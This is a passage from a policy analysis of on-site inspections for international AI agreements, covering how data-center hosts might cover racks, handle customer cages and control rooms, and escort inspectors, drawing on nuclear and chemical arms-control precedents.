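Joe and Hoiland (2009) give the most practical advice in *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force*. They recommend touring the site before the inspectors come (a "walk-down"), with detailed input from the researchers and building managers. They also want maps precise enough to limit access to the area where the declared activity takes place, with everything else marked "off limits". Researchers at Idaho worried that they might lose a competitive advantage by sharing information. Lawyers, engineers and scientists tended to read the same rules differently, which Joe and Hoiland consider useful because no single person is likely to judge correctly both what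 helps the IAEA and what harms the country.

The advice about walking the site applies directly to a data center, but whether the advice about maps does depends on the rule being verified. If inspectors only want to confirm what one declared hall contains, a precise map keeps them away from unrelated rooms and does little to hinder the inspection, but if they are looking for undeclared clusters, they most need to check the areas marked "off limits".

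A better model for that search is the *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Both countries had to draw site diagrams to scale, showing the boundaries, the road and rail exits, and every structure intended for the items subject to inspection. A comparable plan of a data center would show all its rooms and rack positions to scale. The host could shade the spaces it wanted to protect but would still have to include them on the plan.

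Livermore's published lessons concern its declarations. Dougan and Blair (2006), in *Lessons Learned*, found that the laboratory had no single list of its projects. They never reached one of the lead researchers, and the managers of the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, had not heard of the protocol. Reviewing five entries took 20 days, compared with six weeks the year before. A data center operator that asked its customers and suppliers what to protect might face similar delays, so it should list those items long before any inspection is announced.

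The list also needs upkeep, because AI operators replace their hardware often and a year-old plan could easily miss secrets in the newer racks. Joe and Hoiland stress yearly record keeping and passing knowledge on to new staff. Coordinators from the laboratories were still comparing best practices at a 2015 workshop, described in *Report on July 2015 Additional Protocol Coordinators Best Practices Workshop* (Gitau, Burbank and Finch, 2016).

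### Treating the items in a hall

The table applies the routine to the main items in and around a data hall. The treatments are extrapolations, and some would change depending on the agreement's rule. Serial numbers need negotiation under any of the three kinds of rule, so the host should cover them only if inspectors have another way to identify the machines.

| Item | Treatment | What inspectors should still see |
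|---|---|---|
| Labels and barcodes | Cover the sensitive name or number | The rack number |
| Rack doors | Keep them closed and cover only what shows through | The size of the rack and its power and coolant connections |
| Cable trays | Cover the tags, leave the trays open | The number and paths of the cables, if the rule concerns clusters |
| Status lights | Cover fault and activity lights | The power lights |
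| Local consoles | Log off and close the lid | The console and its connections |
| Wall screens | Switch them off or show a blank page | The screen itself |
| Papers | Move them to a locked cabinet on the site | The cabinet, if they ask where the papers are |
| Whiteboards | Cover the writing without wiping it | That there is a covered board |

Taping over a label hides little more than a name or number. An inspector can still recognize the server, count the machines and follow the cables. Taping is also tedious. If each of the 400 racks in the example hall had one label on the front and one on the back, staff would need 800 strips of tape. If each rack held eight servers, as at Colossus, and each server had its own tag, they would need 3,200 more. Ordinary tape can also damage a sticker when someone pulls it off. An American indictment alleges that serial numbers were moved with a hair dryer,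 so inspectors would have good reason to examine any sticker the host had handled. A paper sleeve that does not touch the adhesive would cause fewer disputes.

Covering the face of a rack hides the server model, the number of servers, the lights and the front sockets. Inspectors can still see where the rack stands and what goes into it, and they can feel whether warm air comes out of the back. From this they might be able to tell whether the rack is running and roughly how much power it uses, but they could not count its accelerators.

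A screen in front of a whole row is easier to put up but much worse for the inspection, because it can hide how many racks there are as well as what they contain. In the example hall, the 20 doubtful racks might fill a single row, so one screen could conceal the entire violation. Inspectors should accept a screened row only if they can check it in some other way.

Staff can log off a display in a few seconds, and the hardware stays in plain view. Logging off hides whatever the screen was showing, which may include the names of jobs and customers, the load on each machine or a list of faults. Inspectors lose little information unless the agreement limits how the machines are used, in which case the screen may be the most direct evidence in the room. Staff should sign out completely, because touching a keyboard can dismiss a screen saver and an alarm window may open on top of a locked page.

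### Making the covers themselves open to inspection

A host can use a cover to deceive inspectors, for instance by making it larger than necessary or by moving hardware behind it. Missile inspectors faced this problem under START, the 1991 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. They had to check how many reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, were on a missile. The host covered the front of the missile to protect the design, but the covers raised doubts about the count.

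The United States said that its Trident II submarine missiles carried no more than eight reentry vehicles each. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes how the country responded to concerns about confirming this. American officials demonstrated a measuring device at a submarine base in Georgia in February 2005. In later inspections, the inspectors would view the installed cover for 15 minutes, and then two pairs of them would watch the base's staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the rocket motor. The benchmark was 23 or 24 centimeters, depending on the configuration. If the average measurement was within three centimeters of the benchmark, the inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit of eight. Presumably, a cover in the usual position left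 no room for extra warheads.

Russia offered a more elaborate procedure for its SS-25 missile, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out. At a demonstration in February 2006, both sides signed a report with four measurements of the cover, including its assembled length of 229 centimeters. At each later inspection, the inspectors would measure the cover twice and accept averages within five percent of the recorded figures. Escorts would thread a wire through the rear frame so that nobody could take the frame apart unnoticed, and tie a cord to the frame with its ends visible outside the cover. The inspectors would seal both before the viewing and check the seals afterwards.

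The U.S. Department of Defense records that inspectors of another Russian missile, the SS-18, could look at the soft covers and seal the doors to adjacent rooms. The seals would have stopped anyone from moving hardware in or out unseen.

Based on these procedures, the two sides could agree in advance on the size of a standard rack cover, with openings for the rack number, the power light and the pipes. Inspectors would examine the empty cover, watch the host's staff put it on, and then seal its edges. The sealed cover makes it difficult to change the rack's contents while inspectors are in the building. It does not prove what those contents are, and a computer has no equivalent of the fixed distance on a Trident missile.

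New START also provides a model for labels. Each missile had a unique identifier, and the inspected country had to repeat it on the outside of any launch canister that held the missile. Inspectors had the right to read the identifier from a spot their escort chose. A host that covers a rack could copy the rack number onto the cover, so inspectors still know which rack it is.

Covers might also block the view of the security cameras that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would point at the accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors check such cameras on site for tampering. A host that hung a sheet between the camera and the rack for every visit would create a regular gap in the recording. The host should cover the rack only on the visitors' side, or the inspectors should seal the cover before it blocks the camera's view.

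### Heat, leaks and fire

Missiles can sit under a cover for hours, but a running server needs a constant flow of air. The flow depends on how much heat the rack produces and how much the air warms on its way through:

airflow = power ÷ (air density × specific heat of air × temperature rise)

An ordinary 10-kilowatt rack needs about 0.55 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through. A 100-kilowatt AI rack cooled only by air would need 5.5 cubic meters per second. That air would have to move at 4.6 meters per second, or about 17 kilometers an hour, through a rack front 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high. The calculation is based on an air density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter and a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius.

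If a cover halves the airflow, the air warms twice as much. Air that enters at 24 °C would then leave at 54 °C instead of 39 °C. The server's fans would speed up to compensate, but only within limits.

A cover that blocks all airflow traps heat in the rack. If the equipment weighs a metric ton and each kilogram takes half a kilojoule to warm by one degree, the average temperature would rise by 1.2 °C a minute in an ordinary 10-kilowatt rack and by 12 °C a minute in a 100-kilowatt AI rack. The ordinary rack would be 30 °C hotter after 25 minutes, and the AI rack after two and a half minutes. The chips would slow down or switch off sooner, because they heat up before the metal around them does. These are rough estimates from basic physics, so an operator would have to test a cover on one of its own racks and watch the temperature before covering 400.

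A cover is less dangerous on a liquid-cooled rack because it does not block the flow of coolant. However, many liquid-cooled servers still use fans to cool some of their parts. If liquid removed 80 percent of the heat from a 100-kilowatt rack, air would have to remove the other 20 kilowatts, at least twice what an ordinary rack produces. The host should therefore not assume that coolant pipes make it safe to wrap an AI rack in plastic.

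An open mesh lets air through, but it slows the air somewhat and hides less than a solid sheet. A screen that stands well away from the rack, with gaps above and below, would hide the equipment from the aisle and still let air in. At the back of the rack, staff must not block the hot air or open a gap that lets it return to the cold aisle. In a hall with walls around its hot aisles, the simplest way to hide the cabling is to keep the aisle doors shut.

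A cover over the hoses of a liquid-cooled rack could hide a leak until it reached the electronics or the floor. The host should leave the hoses and their joints exposed, which also helps inspectors judge the rack's power draw.

Cloth and plastic can also burn. A large sheet may keep smoke from reaching a detector, block a sprinkler's spray or narrow an escape route. Fire rules vary by location, so the operator should have its fire-safety staff approve the materials and positions when it writes the plan. Emergency switches and exit signs must always stay uncovered.

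If a cover caused machines to overheat and shut down, the operator would lose work and inspectors could lose evidence of what the accelerators were doing. Inspectors might also suspect that the host had overheated the rack on purpose.

### How much to cover

A host that covers only its most sensitive racks shows inspectors which racks are sensitive. In its advice on clues that give away military plans, the U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 530–1* (2005) describes contrasts with a normal pattern as the most reliable means of detection, because an observer has to recognize them but need not understand them. The regulation also warns that unusual or highly visible security around one item draws attention to its importance.

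Suppose that 12 of the 400 racks in the example hall each contain a secret custom server, and that the inspectors know how the host chooses which racks to cover. If the host covers only those 12 racks, every covered rack contains one. If the 12 are in one row and the host covers all 20 racks in that row, a covered rack has a 60 percent chance of containing one. If the host covers all 400, the chance falls to 3 percent.

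Covering more racks protects the host's secret better but makes the inspection less useful to inspectors searching for the 20 racks of undeclared accelerators. If the host covers 12 racks, at least eight of those 20 must be in view. If it covers the whole row or the whole hall, all 20 might be hidden.

Small, uniform covers work better for both the host and the inspectors. A strip over the same part of every rack hides customers' names without singling out any customer, and inspectors can still see the servers. This works for text but not for hardware whose shape is secret. To hide such hardware, the host might have to cover the faces of more racks than necessary, then give inspectors a way to check some of them.

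Random checks are another reason for uniformity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Because the host cannot predict which ones they will choose, it has to prepare every rack the same way, and the covers must leave the monitoring equipment within inspectors' reach.

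Large covers also make inspectors suspicious. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. According to the workshop summary, inspectors naturally doubt a host's use of managed access and become suspicious when it seems excessive. In mock inspections at American military sites, hosts had tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible, and participants ranked these briefings among the worst they knew of.

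British trial inspections at government sites led to more generous advice. No building was too sensitive for some form of access if the host prepared carefully, and being open where there was nothing to protect made the host more credible. But when staff seemed overeager, inspectors felt they were being led. These lessons come from exercises, since no country had requested a real challenge inspection by then. They still give a host a practical reason to cover little, and each additional cover is also one more thing to explain.

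### Removing material without destroying evidence

An honest host that sanitizes a room keeps the material it removes. Staff can move a network diagram to a locked cabinet and produce it later, perhaps with the customers' names covered. If they shred it, neither side can show whether it was relevant.

Some routine security practices therefore have to stop when a host learns of an inspection. The Range Commanders Council recommends shredding sensitive papers into pieces no larger than 3/8 by 1½ inches. This is normally sensible, but an inspector who found a full shredder bin on the morning of an inspection could not tell a routine cleanup from a cover-up. Crushing old disks, shipping out retired servers and automatically deleting old logs create the same problem. The host should suspend all of these practices or continue them only with the inspectors' consent. The host should also cover whiteboards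 with paper instead of wiping them, because wiping would erase the evidence along with the secret.

Switching equipment off requires similar caution. Logging off a console ends one person's session and normally leaves the jobs on the servers running, but turning off a server erases its working memory, including whatever the accelerators were computing. An AI agreement should therefore let the host switch off only screens and indicators, and forbid it to stop, move or rename jobs as part of preparing for an inspection.

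The host can support its account by keeping records. For each cover, it should record the location, the kind of information underneath, whose secret it is, and who put the cover on and when. For each item that staff removed, it should record where the item came from and where it is now. If staff switched something off, they should note what state it was in before.

The record should also include decisions to leave something uncovered. In *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017) advise countries to record why they decided an activity did not need declaring. The note helps them answer later questions and avoid repeating the work. In a data hall, such a note could explain why staff taped over the labels in one row and not in the next.

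Photographs taken before and after covering would make the record more convincing, but the two sides would have to agree on who takes them. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected the host's staff to take any pictures, with one copy for each side, and preferred instant film because digital images were too easy to manipulate. Today the host could solve that problem by giving inspectors a hash of each digital image on the spot, without revealing the picture.

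A complete record of the covered items would itself be sensitive, because it would list everything in the hall that the host most wants to hide. The host could keep the full record in a sealed envelope on the site and give the inspectors a shorter one that lists each cover's number, its location and a general reason for it, such as "customer name" or "supplier's design".

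## Customer cages and network operations centers

A host can cover its own racks, but the machines in a customer cage belong to someone else, who may not let the host touch them. Screens in a network operations center are also difficult to cover, because the staff need them to keep the site running.

### Who owns what

The land, buildings and machines of an AI data center often have different owners. Bisnow reported that at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe secured the 900 acres through a ground lease from another developer, Lancium. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. OpenAI probably has the most secrets at the site and on the chips, although it owns neither.

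Financiers and rival AI companies can also have a stake in a data center's chips. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes a lease that SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, signed on December 1. A company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy the accelerators and rent them to SpaceX. xAI has also begun renting large amounts of computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). If both kinds of deal covered the same chips in one hall, a financier would own them, one AI company would run them and a rival would use them.

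In a shared hall, these rights depend on the contract between the operator and each customer. Under the agreement that Equinix offers US government customers, the customer gets a license to use the space, not a lease, and keeps ownership of its equipment. Equinix does not monitor that equipment, so its staff could not tell inspectors what a caged machine was doing. Both sides must keep each other's confidential information secret unless a law, a court or another government body requires disclosure, and then they may disclose only as much as necessary. Placing equipment in the building does not count as disclosing information to Equinix, so the clause seems to protect what customers tell Equinix but not what a visitor can see in their cages.

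Under Equinix's *Platform Security*, visitors may not take photographs, partly to keep customers anonymous, and the company does not disclose where any customer's cage is. Equinix would have to break this policy to lead inspectors to a named customer's cage.

An AI agreement would therefore need national laws that override such promises. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) summarizes a limited example, a bill Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026. The bill would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, but not what is inside customer cages. It would also void any confidentiality clause that prevented this reporting. The law firm considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form this session.

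### What visitors can see through the mesh

Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2013) compares customer cages to zoo cages because they offer "full visibility into what's inside, but from a safe distance". *Cage*, a definition by another operator, eStruxture, makes the same comparison. MH-USA's *Server Cages & Data Center Security Enclosures* describes a standard mesh that has openings two inches square and is over 80 percent open. An inspector walking to one customer's cage could recognize the servers in every cage along the aisle and perhaps read some of the labels.

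Operators usually deal with this by controlling visitors. Equinix escorts visitors to the space listed on their ticket unless they have an access card for it. EdgeConneX lets guests photograph only their own equipment. These rules are meant for people working on their own machines, but inspectors come to look at someone else's.

Customers that need more space can rent a suite with solid walls. Inspectors walking past would learn nothing about the equipment inside, so the walls would protect a customer whether or not it was breaking the rules.

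### Consent and warrants

Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the American government must normally ask for consent before it brings IAEA inspectors into a private site for complementary access. The "owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge" may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, and the judge hears only the government's side unless the government requests otherwise. The application must list the areas, items and documents to be searched. It must also show either that there is probable cause to believe a required report is wrong or incomplete, or that officials chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria.

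When the Additional Protocol requires access within two hours, officials need neither consent nor a warrant, to the extent the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows. The rule is stricter for chemical weapons challenge inspections, where *22 USC 6725* requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause if the site refuses. Under a similar rule for AI, an American judge would have to find probable cause for a foreign government's suspicion before inspectors could enter a site that refused them.

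Shared sites take more work to inspect. The summary of Tucker's 2002 workshop notes that if a site has two or three owners and all of them refuse, the US government must obtain a separate warrant for each. It also warns that a host may need considerable time to find out who owns the site. If the example hall contained ten cages and every customer refused, officials might need ten warrants, plus one more if the operator refused.

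The current rules do not make clear whether the operator can consent for everyone. The law lists the owner, operator, occupant and agent as alternatives, which suggests that consent from one of them might be enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*, consent covers almost any area or item at the location, but whoever gives it must have the authority to do so. An operator may lack that authority over a locked cage. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house. It is unclear whether a company with only a license to its cage would have the same protection against a treaty inspection.

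Under the same regulation, if the IAEA cannot get access to one location, officials may ask whoever controls an adjacent one for consent. In a data hall, the operator controls the aisle outside the cage, so inspectors might be able to look through the mesh with the operator's permission alone. They could see which machines were in the front racks but could not test them or read every serial number.

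The penalties would probably not deter a large AI company. Anyone who willfully obstructs an authorized visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. Even at the maximum, a customer hiding $20 million of accelerators could obstruct a visit for 800 days before the penalties equaled the value of the hardware.

According to Tucker's summary, most other countries do not require a magistrate's warrant for a chemical inspection. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for instance, a government minister authorizes the inspectors' entry. An AI agreement that left the rules on access to national law could therefore give inspectors faster entry to a cage in London than to one in Virginia.

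### Ways to handle a cage

**Screening the mesh** protects the neighbors whose cages the inspectors pass. Accu-Tech describes perforated aluminum panels, with holes 1.25 inches square, that keep people walking by from seeing clearly inside. With permanent panels, staff would not have to hang sheets before every visit. Like other covers, however, the panels could obstruct air, sprinklers and cameras, and EdgeCore's *Rules and regulations* forbid any structure that impedes airflow in a data hall. If inspectors have a question about the screened cage, someone must open it or take down a panel.

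**Routing inspectors around other cages** puts almost no burden on the host if another aisle leads to the area they are inspecting. The avoided cages should still appear on the floor plan so that inspectors know what they have not seen.

**Getting consent in advance** would prevent most disputes when inspectors arrive. An operator could write inspections into its contracts, and a customer that objected could rent elsewhere. But a customer might still refuse on the day. Equinix's agreement gives a party 30 days to correct a breach, while a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides extend it. The contract would need a faster remedy, such as letting the operator unlock the cage. Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments* offers a precedent, since it allows customers to install their own locks but reserves Equinix's right to enter in an emergency.

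**Having the customer's own escort attend** fits existing practice at these buildings, since customers often bring guests. A customer's engineer can also explain the machines, which the operator's staff usually cannot. But the customer would need enough notice to send someone, and a guilty customer could use that time to hide evidence. A fixed deadline would help. If nobody came by then, the operator would open the cage with a government official present.

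**Admitting one inspector** is a practice from inspections of chemical sites. Tucker's summary gives the example of a team that waits at the door of a pilot plant while one member walks through to check for prohibited weapons or activities. This would protect little in a mesh cage, because the rest of the team could see in from outside, but it makes more sense for a suite or a screened cage. The inspector would need to recognize an accelerator, and the rest of the team would depend on that one person's account.

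For most cages, advance consent and a customer's escort look like the best combination, with screens on the neighboring cages if the airflow permits.

### How an unexamined cage becomes a gap

Suppose the 20 doubtful racks in the example hall fill one row. The host could put a cage around the row, screen it and say it belongs to a customer. If the agreement exempted customers' equipment, the entire violation would be exempt. The customer might be a shell company the host set up for this purpose.

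Inspectors should record a cage they could not enter as unchecked, whatever the reason for the refusal. They should also learn who owns the machines inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners register their AI chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and estimates that this would take less than a year to set up. A registry would force the host to name an owner whose business inspectors could examine, though it would not expose a determined liar.

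Inspectors could also use a cage's power use to judge what it holds without entering it. EdgeCore may disconnect circuits if a customer draws more power than its contract allows, so the company presumably measures each customer's load. Twenty ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each would use 200 kilowatts, while 20 AI racks would use 2 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends comparing a data center's expected and actual power use, but warns that this is difficult if the building mixes AI chips with other computers. Separate readings for each cage would reduce that problem.

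They would not eliminate it. A host that kept the cage's load at 200 kilowatts could still run up to about 160 accelerators, a tenth of what 20 AI racks could hold. With that many, it could reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about ten weeks, compared with one week for 20 full racks. Under a limit that low, someone would still have to look inside the cage.

Scher and colleagues propose the more drastic solution of separating AI chips from unrelated computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within one to two years, assuming strong political will. But competing AI companies could still have cages next to each other.

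### What the control room shows

A landlord's network operations center mainly shows the condition of the building. Equinix watches for power, temperature, fire and security problems, and its camera system automatically brings up the relevant view when an alarm goes off. Customers' computing jobs would appear on the customers' own screens, probably somewhere else. A company that runs its own hall may have both kinds of information in one room. Inspectors checking a limit on use should find out whose control room they are visiting, because a landlord's may show nothing about the jobs.

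The table lists what the screens might show. The uses and risks are extrapolation.

| Display | How it could help inspectors | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Site map | They can compare the rooms with the declared floor plan | Where a saboteur could do the most damage |
| Load by row or rack | They can find racks that use more power than their declared contents should | How busy the operator or a customer is |
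| Faults and repair tickets | They may find accelerator parts listed for a "storage" rack | Hardware models and how often they fail |
| Customer names | They can match each cage to its declared owner | Who rents space in the building |
| Security alarms and door records | They can see which doors staff opened after learning of the inspection | Where the cameras and sensors are |

A single load map could direct inspectors to a suspicious row that they might otherwise take hours to find. A host that is complying with the agreement therefore has a reason to show some of these screens, since they could shorten the rest of the visit.

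### How much of the control room to show

Blanking every screen would protect the secrets but endanger the site, because staff could miss a cooling failure. Equinix promises customers that temperatures will be outside 18 to 27 °C for less than four minutes a month, and an AI rack with no airflow could overheat in less time than that. The host would have to move the monitoring to another room before blanking this one, and inspectors would then see only an empty room with dark screens.

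A prepared display seems more useful. The host could show the site map and each row's load, replace customers' names with codes and leave out the cameras. Staff would keep their normal screens, turned away from the visitors.

The host could edit the figures. If it left out the 20 doubtful racks, the display would add up to 38 megawatts, while the meter on the hall's supply to the racks would read 40. A more careful host would spread the missing 2 megawatts over the other rows, so inspectors should also read the meters on a few rows themselves. They could check that the display is live by choosing a door for an escort to open and seeing whether the screen changes.

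From the doorway, inspectors can confirm that the room exists and that people are working there. They might be able to read a large wall screen but not the small ones, so the host would blank or replace the large one. Inspectors could then do little more than check the floor plan.

If an agreement caps accelerators and inspectors are free to count the chips in the data hall, the host could reasonably exclude the network operations center from the inspection. The case for showing inspectors a prepared display there is stronger when they are looking for undeclared clusters or have had to accept closed cages.

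Whatever the two sides choose, the staff on duty must be able to work. One person from the host, rather than the operators, should answer the inspectors' questions, and both sides should agree beforehand that the inspectors will step out if a serious alarm goes off. Under U.S. rules in the eCFR, IAEA inspectors must already follow a site's safety and security requirements, which site representatives explain in the opening briefing.

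### Control rooms in another city or country

Many operators watch several data centers from one control room, which may be hundreds of kilometers away, so inspectors at the data center could find no screens to inspect. An American warrant must list the areas to be searched, so one for the data hall would not normally cover a room in another city. If the room is abroad, the host state may have no power to open it.

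The simplest solution is to show the prepared display on a computer at the inspected site. American rules for nuclear visits already let inspectors review supporting records by remote computer access, through the Host Team. A live display would go further, but inspectors could still check it against the meters and doors.

Remote staff could also interfere with the inspection by stopping a training run or moving it to another data center while the inspectors were still in the lobby. An agreement could require the operator to log every command its staff send to the site from the moment they learn of the inspection. A customer that controls its own machines would have to keep a similar log, because the building's operator would not see those commands.

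## Escorted routes

Inspectors walk past other parts of the site on the way to a cage or a control room, and the host normally chooses the route. A well-chosen route can greatly reduce how much the host has to cover, but it can also keep inspectors away from a room they ought to check.

In 1967, an American exercise called Field Test 34 measured how much inspectors could learn by touring a plant. Military officers stood in for Soviet inspectors at four nuclear plants and monitored the destruction of 72 weapons, 32 of them fakes. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes how the plants set fixed routes and put up barriers and curtains to keep people from straying into unrelated areas. With the least access, the officers could learn 34 classified facts, 21 of them just by touring the plants. With the most access they could learn 112, but only 22 of these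 came from the tours, so the cameras and Geiger counters they now carried added almost nothing to what they could learn by touring. The plants had not tried to hide these facts, so better preparation would presumably have protected some of them.

### How a route limits what inspectors see

A data center host would probably bring inspectors into the hall through the door farthest from the control room and from other customers' cages. If that door is at the end of the rows, inspectors can count the rows as they come in but see most of the racks only from the side.

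Closed doors along the route can cause arguments. In a fictional scenario that a US Defense Department official wrote for Tucker's 2002 workshop on chemical inspections, inspectors may enter only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. On the way out, their leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway, and the hosts refuse to let the team in. The hosts have also sent the staff home, supposedly to make the inspection easier, and some buildings stay locked for a while because nobody can find the keys. A data center host should send someone with keys and access codes along with the group.

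Distance protects small print. In good light, a person with normal eyesight can just read a letter that fills a twelfth of a degree of their view, so:

maximum reading distance ≈ 690 × height of the letter

An inspector could read three-millimeter print on a serial-number sticker from about two meters away, and a five-centimeter rack number from about 34 meters. An inspector on a path three meters from the racks could therefore read the rack numbers but not the serial numbers. But nobody can stay three meters from the racks inside an aisle 1.2 meters wide, so the host would have to keep inspectors at the end of the aisle or cover the stickers.

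In such a narrow aisle, four inspectors and their escorts would have to walk in single file. Those at the back might not hear the explanations, and an escort at the front could not see what they were doing. Smaller groups are easier to watch and can move at the inspectors' pace. If the escort sets the pace, the host can hurry the group past a sensitive row or use up the inspectors' time with a long talk beside a harmless one.

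Inspectors who are not in the hall need somewhere to wait. An office with a whiteboard would be a poor choice for the host because the whiteboard might show sensitive information. A bare corridor with a view of the hall's other exit would suit both sides, since it would reveal little and the waiting inspectors could see whether anyone was taking equipment out. If the group leaves through the door it came in by, the inspectors can look again at the same racks and doors. A different exit would show them more of the building.

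### Escorts and devices

Routine chemical inspections in Britain give an idea of the staff required. A team usually has two to four inspectors, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UKNA, the government office that handles these inspections. The government normally sends two officials and a technical adviser from its defense laboratory at Porton Down. The company adds people who can explain the plant.

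At the airport, the technical adviser checks the inspectors' equipment against a list of approved items. On site, the inspectors get a room they can lock and seal. Before the inspectors leave, the officials make sure that all the team's computer drives have been erased and that the team takes no documents without the company's consent.

In a data hall, escorts would have to open doors, keep the group on the agreed path, watch for forbidden recordings and find someone to answer technical questions. They should also write down each request they refuse, with the time and the reason.

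The rules on devices might look like this. They are extrapolated from the chemical and nuclear exercises.

| Item | The host's concern | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and watches | Hidden recording or transmission | Inspectors leave them in a locker, and the host provides a clock |
| Cameras | Pictures that show more than the inspectors asked about | The host's staff take the pictures, and each side gets a copy |
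| Notebooks | Copies of port maps or customer names | The host supplies numbered pages and reviews them, and disputed pages stay on site under both sides' seals |
| Tape measures | Very little | Inspectors bring their own |
| Thermometers and power meters | Hidden recorders | The host supplies several identical ones, and inspectors choose which to use |

The clock matters because inspectors who have handed in their watches cannot tell how much of their time is left.

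Inspectors have good reason to worry about instruments that the host supplies. In Field Test 34, the hosts cheated in 80 measurements of plutonium and uranium by swapping material or rigging the equipment, in some cases by remote control, and the inspectors caught only three. Cliff and colleagues suggest that the host produce several copies of each device, so that inspectors can take one away to examine and keep the rest under seal. A tape measure avoids most of this trouble because either side can check it by eye.

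### The exercises in Norway, 2008 and 2009

Britain and Norway ran the most detailed public trials of escorted access. They began working together in 2007 on ways to verify that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead. They invented a nuclear-armed state, Torland, which had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and a state without nuclear weapons, Luvania, which would check one of them. To avoid spreading real secrets, they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

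In December 2008, the inspectors toured the mock weapons laboratory in Norway to learn its layout, negotiate how they would monitor the work, and decide how many people they needed and where to put them. The hosts warned that they would cancel the visit if anyone kept a forbidden item, and that an inspector who left partway through could not rejoin the group. The hosts also turned down a request to measure the bomb outside its container. The inspectors admitted that they had made this request partly to get more time to look at the bomb's shape.

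By the end, both sides wrongly thought they had settled most issues, and the planners had to hold another meeting to fill the gaps. They recorded the results in a set of imaginary minutes, which many of the British players never read.

During the main visit, in June 2009, inspectors followed the bomb through several days of dismantling. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), the two governments' joint account, lists the hosts' controls. Inspectors passed identity checks each time they entered the high-security area. They gave up phones and watches, went through a metal detector and pretended to change into the hosts' clothing. The hosts covered sensitive objects, marked forbidden zones and lent the inspectors numbered notepads and pens. At the exit, the hosts collected the notepads and read every page. In a separate room in the low-security area, the inspectors could use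 their own equipment and talk with few restrictions. Cliff and colleagues, whose organization observed the exercise independently, add that inspectors could not even bring in tissues, although several had severe colds.

The escorting went wrong because the hosts had too few people. The same staff had to guard the inspectors and help them with their work, and some were unsure which job was theirs. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. The agreed plan was for the hosts' staff to take every measurement, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all. The UK-Norway Initiative suggests assigning some escorts to security and others to technical help, or giving each escort one area or activity so that they need to learn only the rules for that part.

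During the exercise, an employee who hadn't been told about it pulled on a sealed door. The inspectors found the disturbed seal, and imaginary camera footage showed what had happened. Cleaners, repair crews and customers' engineers could easily disturb a seal in the same way at a data center.

The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, although they could not prove that the bomb was genuine. The hosts believed that they had protected their secrets. The inspectors called the hosts' cooperation exemplary, and Cliff and colleagues think that the hosts' openness contributed to the inspectors' confidence. This is a reason for caution, because a dishonest host can also be friendly.

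### The 2010 exercise

The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, so the planners wanted a harder test. In December 2010, they moved to a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. This time Britain hosted and Norway sent the inspectors. Some had inspected chemical or nuclear sites before, and others had been hosts in the earlier exercises. The staff set up a low-security building with the checkpoints and procedures of a typical nuclear weapons complex.

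The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom*, a separate paper about this exercise, explains that the planners deliberately made the hosts difficult. The hosts were to put security first, act as if they had little inspection experience, and wait for requests instead of offering help. The planners expected a confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

The first day was for negotiations. The inspectors had prepared a safety plan and an outline of their report. They expected a full briefing, access to every relevant area and drawings that would help them find diversion routes, by which material could be removed without their noticing. They also wanted to confirm the site's location by satellite navigation and learn how the host would transport the bombs.

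The hosts refused to provide maps or drawings because they considered the layout part of the site's security. They banned satellite navigation and revealed nothing about the vehicles or timetable. They also would not describe how the bomb's container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal or radiation detector would work on it.

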